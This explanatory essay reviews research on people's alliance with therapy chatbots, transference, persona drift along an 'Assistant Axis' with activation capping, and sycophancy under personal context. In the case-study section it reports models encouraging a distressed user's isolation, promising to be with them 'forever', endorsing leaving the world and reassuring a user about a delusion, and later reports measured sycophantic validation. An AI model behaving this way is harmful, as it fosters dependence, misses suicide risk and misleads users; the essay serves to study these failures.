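Users felt more respected by Wysa than helped by it. The bond was the strongest part of the alliance and the tasks the weakest, and of the twelve statements, the one about becoming clearer on how to change scored lowest. At that time, Wysa's software classified what the user had typed and chose a reply that the company's staff had written in advance. Such a program could not like anyone, yet users gave "I believe Wysa likes me" an average score of 3.72. The bond score evidently reflects the user's experience far more than anything about the program.

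The study has other weaknesses. Two of its four authors worked for Wysa, and the comparison with human therapy relied on scores from other studies. The researchers invited 67,215 new users, so the 1,205 who answered were probably keener than most. Only 226 answered again three days later, when the average had risen from 3.64 to 3.75, a change that was not statistically significant.

In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how such bonds form by asking 26 adults to use Woebot and Wysa for four weeks and keep a diary. Eighteen reported at least a light bond with one of the chatbots, including people with high and low well-being. The fit between person and chatbot often mattered. Some participants wanted to lead the conversation, others wanted the chatbot to lead, and some were frustrated when a chatbot would not accept the kind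 of answer they wanted to give.

*Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close*, an article for the University of Sussex (Welstead, 2025), reports on an analysis by the university's researchers of feedback from 4,000 users of the Wysa app. The researchers describe a loop in which a user discloses something personal and feels grateful, safe and free from judgment. This can lead to more confidence or energy, and over time to a closer relationship in which the user calls the app a friend, a therapist or occasionally a partner. The researchers conclude that the app works best for users who become emotionally close to it. Feedback can't establish that, since people who felt better for other reasons may also have written about the app more warmly. Runyu Shi, one of the researchers, warned that users of ordinary assistants could get stuck in such a loop "with dangerous perceptions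 going unchallenged".

The first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot that generates its own replies appeared in 2025. Michael Heinz and colleagues gave a chatbot called Therabot to about half of 210 adults and put the rest on a waiting list. Users rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as patients in other studies rate theirs with human therapists. Their depression also fell more than that of the people on the waiting list. Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, puts the effect at about 0.8 standard deviations after eight weeks, which is large. But the participants knew whether they had the chatbot, and enthusiasm for a new technology may account for some of the improvement. Kabrel suggests comparing such a chatbot with one that makes pleasant conversation but offers no therapy.

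*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that tested the effects of the feedback's actual source separately from the effects of who participants believed wrote it. The trial enrolled 263 adults in a nine-week online programme for social anxiety, in which four groups received weekly written feedback on their exercises. A language model wrote the feedback for two groups, and human therapists wrote it for the other two. In each pair, the researchers told one group the true source and misled the other. Participants had agreed in advance that the researchers might mislead them. Before treatment, they rated the programme as more credible when they imagined feedback from a human. However, neither the actual source nor the believed source made a detectable difference to their symptoms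 or to the working alliance.

That is the best evidence so far that people can report as strong an alliance with an AI as with a human, but it does not show that the two are equal. The trial stopped early with 263 of a planned 480 participants, leaving about 44 in each feedback group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. A psychologist read every AI message before it was sent, though none needed changing. All participants followed the same nine modules, which set the goals and tasks before any feedback arrived, so they may have been rating their alliance with the programme as much as with whoever wrote to them. Ruth's conversations have no modules, and nobody checks the AI's replies before she reads them.

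### Whether an alliance with a chatbot is an alliance

Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, argue that working alliance questionnaires measure something other than the alliance when the word "therapist" is removed. They propose the term "digital therapeutic nexus" for the connection between a person and an AI system, and divide it into three levels. Suppose a user writes that they haven't slept since their divorce and fear that everyone is sick of them. At the informational level, the system lists ways to sleep better. At the supportive level, it sympathises, reassures and offers general advice. At the transformational level, it asks about the divorce, the user's earlier relationships and who is around to help. It then works out a plan with the user, challenges them where necessary, and watches for signs that the plan or its relationship with the user is going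 wrong.

In their view, only the third level resembles a working alliance, and no current system reaches it. Below that level, they argue, the system repeats the user's goals back and presents this as agreement, and the user goes along with tasks without having helped to choose them. A therapist has aims that can conflict with the client's, such as wanting the client to manage without therapy, but an assistant often takes its aim from the latest message. In January Ruth wanted to become financially independent, and in April she wants to keep the peace with her brother. An assistant that helps with each goal in turn has not negotiated goals with her, and has missed a conflict between them that a therapist would probably have raised.

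Disagreements and other ruptures in the alliance are common in therapy. Some clients confront the therapist, while others withdraw, giving shorter answers or agreeing too readily. To repair a rupture, the therapist notices it, invites the client to talk about it, and then explains the task better, changes it or admits a mistake. In a 2018 meta-analysis of 11 studies, Catherine Eubanks and colleagues found that clients did better when ruptures were repaired (*r* = 0.29). A client may also learn that a relationship can survive an argument, something Ruth might have had little chance to learn from her father.

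As Kabrel points out, nobody has established whether chatbots can do this, and they have some practical disadvantages. An annoyed user can close the app or start a new conversation, and has no scheduled session at which to discuss what went wrong. An assistant may also end a dispute by apologising and adopting the user's view, so that no disagreement lasts long enough to need repair. Users can mistake this kind of agreement for alliance, and may well score it highly.

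The nexus proposal is a viewpoint article, and some of it goes too far. Cadena and colleagues hold that genuine agreement requires an earlier challenge, but it seems to require only that either party could have objected. A client who wants to sleep better and a therapist who thinks this a sensible aim have agreed on a goal, even if neither argued about it. Cadena and colleagues also stipulate that a system at the third level must work without human supervision, but the reason for this isn't obvious. A company could train an assistant to ask Ruth how the loan fits with what she wanted in January, and Cadena and colleagues expect later systems to do such things. They are less sure that users will tolerate this. Without a strong bond, a user may take a challenge as a refusal to help and leave.

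Others would answer that the client's perception is what matters, even in human therapy. *A dyadic approach of assessing the therapeutic alliance in youth mental health*, a study of young people in mental health and addiction treatment, compared clients' and therapists' ratings of their alliance. When a client reported an unusually strong alliance, the therapist did not reliably report one (*r* = 0.14, not statistically significant). Yet clients who rated the alliance higher than the same therapist's other clients did were more likely to have a good outcome. If clients can benefit even when their therapists see the alliance so differently, it seems odd to dismiss a user's alliance with a chatbot because only the user experiences it.

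This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the scores are meaningless, but it is weaker as a claim that the alliance is only a matter of perception. In the 2018 meta-analysis, outside observers' ratings predicted outcomes nearly as well as clients' own (*r* = 0.22 against 0.25), so the alliance must usually involve something a third person can see, such as a therapist asking about the diary. A chatbot could do some of those things and leave others out, and a user who has never had a therapist would find it hard to tell.

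The influence does not depend on who is right, because in Strong's account the client only has to see the helper as expert, likeable and trustworthy. Ruth may never have negotiated a goal with the assistant, but if she feels that they have been working on her independence since January, she will be slow to dismiss what it tells her about her brother.

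## Transference and the model's shifts of persona

Some of a helper's influence comes from transference, in which a client responds to the helper with feelings and expectations formed in earlier important relationships. For example, a client whose parents were hard to please may work anxiously for the approval of a therapist who has never criticised them. The helper's own emotional response to the client is called countertransference. Users might well bring old expectations to an AI assistant, though hardly anyone has measured this. Researchers know rather more about the assistant's side, because they can observe what changes inside some language models as a user becomes distressed.

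### Freud's account

Sigmund Freud, in *The Dynamics of the Transference* (1912), argued that everyone acquires a pattern for loving early in life and repeats it with new people. A patient fits the doctor into this pattern, often as a father, but sometimes as a mother or brother. Freud recognised transference when the patient's feelings went beyond anything the doctor's behaviour could justify. In 1914 he added that patients often repeat what they cannot remember, as when a man defies the doctor without recalling that he used to defy his parents.

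By 1915 Freud was warning doctors not to feel flattered when a patient fell in love with them. He attributed the love to the analytic situation, not the doctor's charms, in the text reprinted in *On Freud's Observations On Transference-Love*. He didn't dismiss it as fake, because he thought all love repeats childhood patterns.

Freud also thought that treatment depended on affectionate transference, because patients use an explanation only if their attachment to the doctor leads them to. He openly called this influence "suggestion", and held that the doctor should use it to make the patient independent in the end. Transference alone could make symptoms disappear, but only while it lasted. If Ruth's panic attacks stopped because the assistant's attention comforted her, Freud would have expected them to return when she stopped using the assistant.

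In his account, the attachment forms easily. A doctor mostly needs to take a serious interest in the patient and allow time, but can spoil the attachment by moralising or by taking the side of someone else, such as the patient's husband or wife. An assistant that is always attentive, seldom moralises and tends to take the user's side would meet these conditions better than many doctors.

### Transference in the laboratory

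Freud explained transference by sexual energy held back from consciousness, which nobody has found a good way to test. The social psychologist Susan Andersen explained it by ordinary memory instead. *Contextual Variability in Personality From Significant–Other Knowledge and Relational Selves* (Andersen, Tuskeviciute and colleagues, 2016) describes how people store detailed knowledge of those who matter to them, and a sense of who they themselves are around each one. When a stranger resembles one of these people, the stored knowledge becomes active and influences the response to the stranger. In the paper's example, a new colleague has your adored older brother's taste for mystery novels and his bombastic laugh. You like him at once, value his opinion unusually highly, and doubt yourself when you disagree with him, which you wouldn't do with any other colleague.

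In the usual experiment, participants write sentences describing someone important to them. Weeks later, in what looks like an unrelated study, they read a description of a stranger. It includes details adapted from either their own sentences or another participant's, so the two groups differ only in whether the resemblance is personal. In a memory test afterward, participants whose stranger resembled their own parent or friend tended to "remember" facts about the stranger that were true of that person but were not in the description. They also liked the stranger more if they loved the person the stranger resembled.

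Andersen and colleagues report that the effect on memory can persist for weeks, and that cues can trigger transference even when people are unaware of seeing them. The experiments are good evidence that people apply old expectations to strangers who slightly resemble someone they already know. They are weaker evidence of how much this matters in a long relationship, because participants usually encountered the stranger only as a set of sentences.

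Ruth's response to the assistant is transference only if it carries over from her relationship with a particular person. For example, she might apologise before every question about money, as she learned to do with her father. Other responses could rest entirely on how the assistant behaves. She could anthropomorphise it, crediting it with human mental states, if she believes that it worries about her. She could also be attached to it, or trust its explanation of a legal form because its last five explanations were correct.

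### Does it help to talk about it?

Psychoanalytic therapists often point transference out. A therapist might suggest to a client who keeps apologising that she seems to expect the same criticism from him as from her father. For most of a century, the only evidence that this helped came from case reports. In 2006, the Norwegian psychiatrist Per Høglend and colleagues published a trial in which they randomly assigned 100 outpatients to a year of weekly therapy with or without such interpretations. The same therapists treated both groups.

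On average, the two groups improved by about the same amount. But patients with a history of poor relationships did better with the interpretations than without them, contrary to the common clinical view that such patients are too fragile for them. The trial compared ways of handling transference, so it doesn't measure how often transference occurs. The finding about patients with poor relationships comes from a subgroup of a fairly small sample, though the difference persisted at later follow-ups. These patients overlap with the people Yirmiya and Fonagy fear could become too credulous towards an AI that seems to understand them.

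### Transference towards a chatbot

*Like I'm Talking to a Real Person* (Holohan and Fiske, 2021) makes the best-known case for taking transference towards chatbots seriously. It treats transference as a product of the whole therapeutic situation, including the room, the schedule and the ways of talking. Replacing the therapist with a chatbot that answers at any hour changes that situation, so transference might still occur but take a different form. The paper cites users who already relate to chatbots in personal terms, such as one who was delighted that Woebot had "remembered" to check in, although the check-ins were automatic.

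In the main example, a patient feels safe with a chatbot because it cannot judge them. The patient's mother was very judgmental, and the patient still sees her as an authority. Without noticing, the patient comes to associate authority with judgment, concludes that such an accepting chatbot can't have authority, and stops taking it seriously. The chatbot's acceptance, which made it easy to confide in, would then have ended the therapy.

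One could object that the term "transference" doesn't apply to chatbots. Psychotherapists contrast transference with the "real relationship", in which, according to *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* (2025), therapist and patient perceive each other appropriately. A chatbot isn't a person whom the user could perceive rightly or wrongly. On this view, a user who finds it disapproving is mistaken about what kind of thing it is, rather than confusing one person with another.

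But transference can arise from the user's side alone. Most of the strangers in Andersen's experiments existed only as written descriptions, and participants still responded to them as they would to a brother or a mother. A user can also misread an assistant's behavior. If Ruth takes "Do you have a budget for this?" as a rebuke when the assistant asks everyone the same question, she has misread it much as she might misread a bank clerk. It remains unclear whether knowing that the assistant is a machine weakens the effect, because Andersen's participants generally believed that the stranger was real.

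*Beyond humanism*, a 2024 article that Holohan co-wrote, proposes transference, rather than deception, as the reason people credit chatbots with understanding. This is a useful correction, since Weizenbaum's secretary knew ELIZA was a program and still wanted to talk to it in private. But it stretches the term "transference", because crediting a program with understanding is anthropomorphism unless the user's expectations come from an earlier relationship.

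There is very little direct evidence of transference towards AI. Holohan and Fiske wrote in 2021 that nobody had yet studied transference in AI therapy, and they described their own scenarios as hypothetical. Some later papers claim more than the evidence supports. *Transference and the psychological interplay in AI-enhanced mental healthcare* (2024) asserts that users project family roles onto Replika, a companion app, but supports this with reports of users feeling safe and understood, which people can also feel with a new friend. *When I see Jodie, I feel relaxed* (2026) describes a participant who wanted advice from a virtual supporter because "that's how it is with my parents". This is suggestive, but the participant was making a deliberate comparison, and many people expect advice from anyone they tell their troubles to. The same paper wrongly cites Holohan and Fiske as having demonstrated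 transference towards AI.

Andersen's method would work well for studying transference to chatbots. Researchers could ask participants to describe important people in their lives, then give an assistant the phrases and habits of either the participant's own father or another participant's father. If only those who met an imitation of their own father came to expect his criticism from the assistant, or deferred to it more easily, that would be transference. An assistant with a memory profile may already have the information needed to imitate such a person, and users would probably not notice the resemblance.

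### Countertransference

Freud treated countertransference as a fault that analysts should overcome. Since about 1950, therapists have also treated it as information. A therapist who feels an unusual urge to rescue a client may be about to offer extra sessions or drop a necessary challenge, while one who feels irritated may become cold. A therapist who notices the feeling has a chance not to act on it. The feeling may also indicate how other people react to the client. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* describes such reactions as valuable information about the inner world of both patient and therapist. Trainees therefore learn to discuss them with a supervisor, and many have therapy themselves.

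In a 2018 meta-analysis, Jeffrey Hayes and colleagues found that clients did slightly worse when their therapists had stronger countertransference reactions (*r* = −0.16) and better when their therapists managed those reactions well (*r* = 0.39). The studies were few and mostly small, and therapists may find it easier to stay composed with clients who are improving.

*Artificial intelligence and psychoanalysis* questions whether an AI that cannot feel emotions could do this work. But a model may have part of the same problem even without feelings. In 1976 the psychoanalyst Joseph Sandler argued that patients unconsciously nudge their analysts into playing a part, such as the strict parent, and that an analyst may notice only after starting to play it. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so a user who writes like a frightened child could draw parental replies from it. This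 would loosely resemble countertransference in function, because the user's distress would have changed the helper's behaviour. A therapist might notice the change by feeling uneasy, but a model's developers need another way to detect it.

### Finding the Assistant inside a model

A language model can write in many voices because it learned from novels, forums and sermons as well as manuals. Post-training makes the helpful Assistant its default character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) investigated how firmly models stay in that character. They studied Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, three models whose internal workings anyone can inspect.

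As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a change in the model's behaviour often corresponds to movement in a particular direction. To find the direction that corresponds to being the Assistant, Lu and colleagues told each model to play 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost. They wrote five instructions for each role and combined each instruction with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model discarded the answers that were out of character. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a point for each role, and did the same for the model answering as itself.

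In all three models, the roles differed most along a line from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. The models' ordinary answers lay almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis, *v*, as the difference between two averages:

*v* = average activations as the Assistant − average activations across the other roles

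A later reply's position on this axis is the projection of its activations, a number that is higher when they are more typical of the Assistant.

The researchers shifted the activations along the axis while the models were writing, to test whether the axis influences behaviour or is only correlated with it. Shifting away from the Assistant made models more likely to take on another identity. For example, when Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked about its origins, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but after the shift it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Larger shifts often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

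The axis seems to partly predate the Assistant. Lu and colleagues also applied it to versions of Gemma and Llama that had not been post-trained. Shifting these models towards the Assistant end made them more likely to complete "My job is to" with a supportive profession, such as therapist or consultant. The Assistant may therefore come partly from how therapists appear in ordinary writing.

### Therapy-like conversations and coding

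Lu and colleagues next measured how the three models moved along the axis during conversations. Three other, more advanced models played the users. Each held 100 conversations, of up to 15 turns, with each tested model on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems, and the nature of AI. In coding and writing conversations, the tested models stayed within the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like and philosophical ones, they moved well away from it, whichever model played the user. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. It happens within a single conversation, unlike the personality changes that upset users when a company updates a companion app.

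Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message, although the word "drift" suggests a model slipping a little further with every turn. They converted each user message into numbers that represent its meaning and used these to predict the next reply's position. The messages accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but for only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept models near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures, such as a user's description of hands shaking too badly for a pottery class, moved them away.

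If this is right, the model drifts from its usual persona mainly because the user's messages become more emotional, and a practical request should bring it back. But the analysis is not conclusive. It pooled all four subjects, so part of the prediction probably reflects only the difference between subjects such as code and grief. Each message also depends on what the model has already written, so a model that encourages confiding could prompt the messages that shift its persona further.

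Moving away from the Assistant persona isn't harmful in itself. Angel and demon personas are about equally far from it. Lu and colleagues argue that distance makes bad behaviour possible but does not determine it. A therapy-like conversation may also call for a somewhat different manner from a coding session.

### Distressed users in the case studies

Lu and colleagues also followed a few longer conversations in which a person or a model played a vulnerable user. In one, the user confided in Qwen about being afraid to tell anyone about a traumatic experience. Qwen presented itself as a listener who would always be there. When the user proposed going off-grid, it replied that it would "walk with you there", and when the user gave up talking to anyone else, it said, "I will be with you forever". It also missed what may have been a reference to suicide. Its activations moved slowly away from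 the Assistant persona throughout the conversation.

Llama was cautious at the start of another conversation, but as the user became attached, it wrote that it had never interacted with anyone like them. When the user finally wanted to leave the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea. In a third conversation, a user came to believe they had discovered a new kind of mind in Qwen. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

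A therapist might recognise the model's role in the first two conversations as that of a rescuer who becomes the client's only confidant. The cases show that such replies can coincide with movement along the axis, but not how often this happens, because the researchers set out to produce conversations that might go wrong.

### Activation capping

To keep models closer to their usual persona, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping. Despite the name, it sets a minimum. At certain layers, the software adjusts the activations *h* as follows:

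*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the current position along it, and *τ* (tau) is the lowest position allowed. If *τ* is 5 and the position is 7, the difference ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ* is 2. The smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 3, the difference is −2, so the formula adds 2*v*, which raises the position to 5. The formula doesn't change any part of the activations that doesn't lie along the axis.

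The researchers set *τ* at the 25th percentile of positions in their collection of role-played and ordinary answers, roughly where an average Assistant answer falls. They applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The cap reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. However, the researchers measured that reduction using prompts that told the models to play harmful characters, so it is little evidence of how the cap would affect conversations with people in distress.

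The only evidence on distressed users is the case studies, which Lu and colleagues replayed with the cap on. Qwen's replies still offered support but encouraged contact with other people, and Llama's treated the suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress. The replays reused the user's original messages, but a real user would have responded to the new replies. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the capped answers are the best way to treat someone at risk. A cap might also make a model too detached for some conversations, and one short test of emotional intelligence could easily miss this.

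### Later evidence

None of the three models was among the most advanced even when the study appeared, none used extended reasoning, and no real users took part. There seems to be no direct replication with people in distress, but several later studies are relevant to the results.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) split the activations of two smaller models into thousands of features. One feature in Gemma 3 4B is normally active when the model plays a character or tells a story. It was active in 4.3% of samples in which the model answered as the ordinary Assistant, but in 23% of those where the user expressed stress, and the replies sometimes became theatrical. In conversations of several turns, Gemma switched into this mode immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B moved into it gradually. Danilov and colleagues think this is related to movement along the Assistant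 Axis. They also found that role-played characters keep many of the Assistant's traits, including a feature for validating the user's emotions that was almost always active. A model that drifts may therefore be closer to the Assistant playing a character than to a different character.

*ContextEcho* (2026) complicates the finding that coding keeps models in character. It reports persona drift during long coding sessions in models from ten organisations. Shortening the stored conversation did not reliably undo the drift, but a single reminder of the intended persona largely did. The sessions were far longer than 15 turns, and coding may keep a model in character for an hour but not for days. *ContextEcho* also scored the models' writing instead of their activations, so both results could be right.

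The axis also varies with language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), the direction for the Assistant matched the English axis less closely in languages with little training text (a similarity of 0.60, where 1 is identical) than in widely used ones (0.73). A cap set in English might therefore work less well for someone confiding in a language with little training text.

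Commercial models differ greatly in how they respond to a user who grows attached. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used a model to play users who increasingly treated the assistant as a person, bonded with it and depended on it, over at most 12 turns. According to the main judge, also a model, six of the eight models tested encouraged this attachment significantly more than in control conversations. A second judge found this for only four, but ranked the eight almost identically. Google's Gemini 3 Flash became markedly more encouraging with each turn, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and two Claude models hardly changed or became slightly less encouraging.

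Models from the same company behaved similarly regardless of size, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that the differences between models come from post-training. Singh and colleagues scored only the replies. Only the companies could check whether the more encouraging models were also moving along an Assistant Axis, because outsiders cannot read the activations of closed models.

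## Sycophancy towards users the model knows

Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or mirroring a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, and a model can do this while keeping to its usual persona. Most early tests used single questions and gave the model no information about the user. Newer tests add personal context and usually find more sycophancy, although some models hardly change and one kind of advice becomes more critical.

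### Three kinds of sycophancy

The simplest kind of sycophancy is agreeing with a false claim. If Ruth wrote that a spoken loan agreement is as easy to enforce as a written one, a sycophantic assistant would tell her she was right. Researchers can measure this by taking questions with known answers, adding a wrong belief to the question or asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, and counting how often the model switches to a wrong one. Models sometimes do this even when they can work out the right answer. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a paper on assistants with lasting memory, cites work in which models reasoned correctly about proofs and finance but still changed the final answer to match the user's.

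An assistant can also validate a user's conduct. Suppose Ruth falsely told her brother that she had already spent the inheritance, then asked the assistant whether that was fair. The assistant could excuse the lie without getting any facts wrong. If she said she had done wrong, it could flatter her by disagreeing. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you".

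Mirroring a user's outlook is harder to detect because every sentence in the answer might be true. If Ruth believes that family comes before money and asks how people usually handle loans to relatives, the assistant could mention only the considerations that fit her belief. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls this perspective sycophancy and acknowledges that how much mirroring is too much depends on one's values.

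Agreement is often correct. If Ruth says she can't afford to lose $60,000, the assistant should agree. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, in which a reply fails to challenge something that needs correcting. Its grading model first labels the user's claim, for example as valid, refuted, contested, or a private experience that nobody else could check. It then places the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Strongly challenging a valid claim is also a mistake, but it doesn't count as inappropriate agreement.

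### Warmth and honesty

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) separates warmth from sycophancy, which people often confuse. Affective alignment concerns tone, including empathy, rapport and validating the user's emotions, while epistemic alignment concerns belief, including adopting the user's opinions or abandoning a position under pressure. Kelley and Riedl argue that a model would ideally adapt its tone to the user but keep its beliefs independent. PersistBench tests assistants with memory, and its judging rule, reprinted in *Memadapter* (2026), likewise counts adapting style as personalization and adapting facts or morals to a user's bias as sycophancy.

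This is a good first test, but legitimate tailoring can also change the substance of an answer. Ruth's unsettled housing is a reason not to lend the money, and it wouldn't apply to someone who owned a home. The best advice for her can depend on her circumstances and long-term aims, but not on which answer she hopes to hear.

Suppose Ruth adds that she has nearly decided to lend her brother the whole $60,000 because he expects his firm to recover by summer. A warm and honest assistant might reply: "I can see why you want to help him, and how much you'd like to avoid a fight. But you may need this money for somewhere to live within the year, and neither of us knows whether the firm will recover. I wouldn't lend all of it. We could work out how much you can afford to lose."

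A warm and sycophantic assistant might reply: "I can see why you want to help him. You know your brother better than anyone, and after the year you've had, it's wonderful that you can still be this generous. Trust your instincts." The two replies sound equally kind, and the sycophantic one contains no obvious falsehood. But it leaves out her housing, which is in the memory profile, and treats her brother's hope as a certainty.

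A sycophantic reply can also be cold. "Your reasoning is sound, and a short-term family loan is appropriate" has no warmth, but it is just as bad for Ruth as a warm endorsement. An honest assistant can sometimes agree with the user. If Ruth had ample savings and understood the risk, it could tell her that lending the money was reasonable.

### Why training can favour agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy, which Kelley and Riedl also give, is that post-training rewards answers people approve of, and personal context makes it easier to predict what a particular person will approve of.

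A small calculation with invented numbers shows why the prediction matters. Suppose an answer that takes a side scores +1 if it is the user's own side and −1 if it isn't, while a balanced answer always scores 0.2. If the model picks the user's side with probability *p*, taking a side earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

which is more than 0.2 whenever *p* is above 0.6. A model with no information about Ruth would guess her side half the time and earn an average of 0, so the balanced answer would do better. If her profile raised *p* to 0.8, taking her side would earn 0.6. The model doesn't work this out when it replies to her. Training simply makes higher-scoring habits more common, and a habit of taking sides scores better when the user's side is easy to guess.

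This explanation assumes that raters prefer agreement, but the evidence for that is weaker than many accounts imply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three public collections of human preferences. The share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in a collection from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruits raters in five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement also came from cases in which the user was right.

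The results are less reassuring for personal matters. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the difference rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was slightly negative (−2.3) in Community Alignment. Public voters therefore seem to favour agreement most in the kind of dispute that people confide to assistants. A company could reduce the problem by choosing and instructing its raters differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that data in which users are mostly right could still teach a model the simpler rule that agreement is rewarded.

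Models that grade other models can have a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for 20 values likely to make a grading model favour sycophantic answers, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They turned each value into grading criteria and used these to train a small Llama model. Criteria that emphasised these values produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that suppressed them. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. The experiment shows that well-meant grading criteria can encourage sycophancy, but it used one small model and values selected to produce the effect.

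### Two weeks of real conversations

Jain and colleagues ran the most realistic test of the effects of personal context. They built a chatbot on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini and had students at American colleges spend two weeks asking it anything they would normally ask a language model. The 38 students who completed the study sent an average of 90 messages each, about schoolwork, money, health, relationships and other topics.

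The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers decide who was at fault. In all ten cases the forum had blamed the person asking. Each request ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", and replies could be at most 75 words long. Another model, GPT-4o, counted a reply as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human judges on about 82% of the replies they checked.

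Each model answered under three conditions: with no context, with a participant's real conversations in its context window, and with a model-written memory profile based on those conversations. The table below shows the share of sycophantic replies without context and the change in percentage points with each type of context.

| Model | Without context | Real conversations added | Memory profile added |
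|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in roughly three in four cases, up from about three in ten without one. The profile was only a few paragraphs long, but it had a much larger effect than the full conversations it was based on.

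The profiles seem to have acted more as a general signal to be supportive than as a guide to what each student wanted to hear. They came with an instruction to personalize, which Jain and colleagues think may have mattered more than the information itself. Unrelated conversations with no details about any user also made some models more sycophantic, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. For the two models the researchers checked, agreement didn't depend significantly on how accurately the model could describe the participant's personality.

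Mirroring followed a different pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration, abortion and taxes, with and without access to a participant's conversations. Participants rated how closely each explanation matched their own politics on a four-point scale. Access to the conversations made no significant difference on average. But, as the usual explanation predicts, the more accurately a model could infer someone's views, the more its explanations reflected them. Ratings were about a quarter of a point higher for GPT 4.1 Mini, and 0.4 higher for Claude, when the model understood a participant's views very accurately than when it didn't understand them at all.

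Two weeks is short compared with Ruth's four months, and 38 students are a small and unusual sample. Jain and colleagues also had to write their own memory profiles because companies don't open their products' memory features to this kind of experiment.

### Advisers and debating partners

Kelley and Riedl tested nine other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several from DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta. Instead of real users, they used 500 short personas that a model wrote from random combinations of age, education, job status, personality and other traits. The tested models answered the same questions with and without a persona, and GPT-4o mini judged which answer showed more of a given quality. A result of 50% means the persona made no difference.

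On average, personas made the models more validating in every conversational setting, though a few models showed no significant increase. In answers to questions from advice forums, the judge found the personalized version more emotionally validating an average of 66% of the time and more hedged or deferential 70% of the time. For conflicts from "Am I the Asshole", the averages were 64% and 68%.

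The effects on belief depended on the task. On the advice questions, the personalized answer accepted the user's framing of the problem more readily than the unpersonalized one only 27% of the time. Models used the persona to suggest a different interpretation of the problem, as a therapist might. On the forum conflicts, personas didn't change how the models assigned responsibility (50%). In the debates, the model argued for a position and the user then agreed or disagreed. The personalized reply was more open to the user's opinion 70% of the time.

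Kelley and Riedl suggest that personal details strengthen whatever role the model has taken on. A model acting as an adviser can use them to diagnose a problem, while one acting as a debating partner treats them as a reason to find common ground. This explanation fits the results, but Kelley and Riedl didn't test it directly. Some of the results also need a cautious reading, because a model that rejects a user's framing may replace it with a worse one. Kwok and colleagues, for example, saw a model call climbing a "shield" against feelings. Being open to an opponent's argument also isn't always a fault, particularly as the researchers had told the models which side to take.

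Longer exchanges are closer to Ruth's situation. In one test, a model playing an adviser supported a user's long-term goal while another model, playing the user, argued over ten rounds for an immediate preference that would undermine it. The adviser increasingly gave way. Giving the adviser the user's persona didn't speed this up, but arguments from the user's supposed personal experience did, and the same was true of debates. If Ruth kept answering the assistant's doubts about the loan with stories of what her brother had done for her, the assistant might well stop supporting her January goal of financial independence. The longer exchanges used only one model, Qwen3 235B.

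### How both studies can be right

Both studies drew on the same forum and used cases in which its community had blamed the person asking. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 became far less likely to find fault with the user when given a memory profile, but the models in Kelley and Riedl's study blamed the user about as much as before when given a persona.

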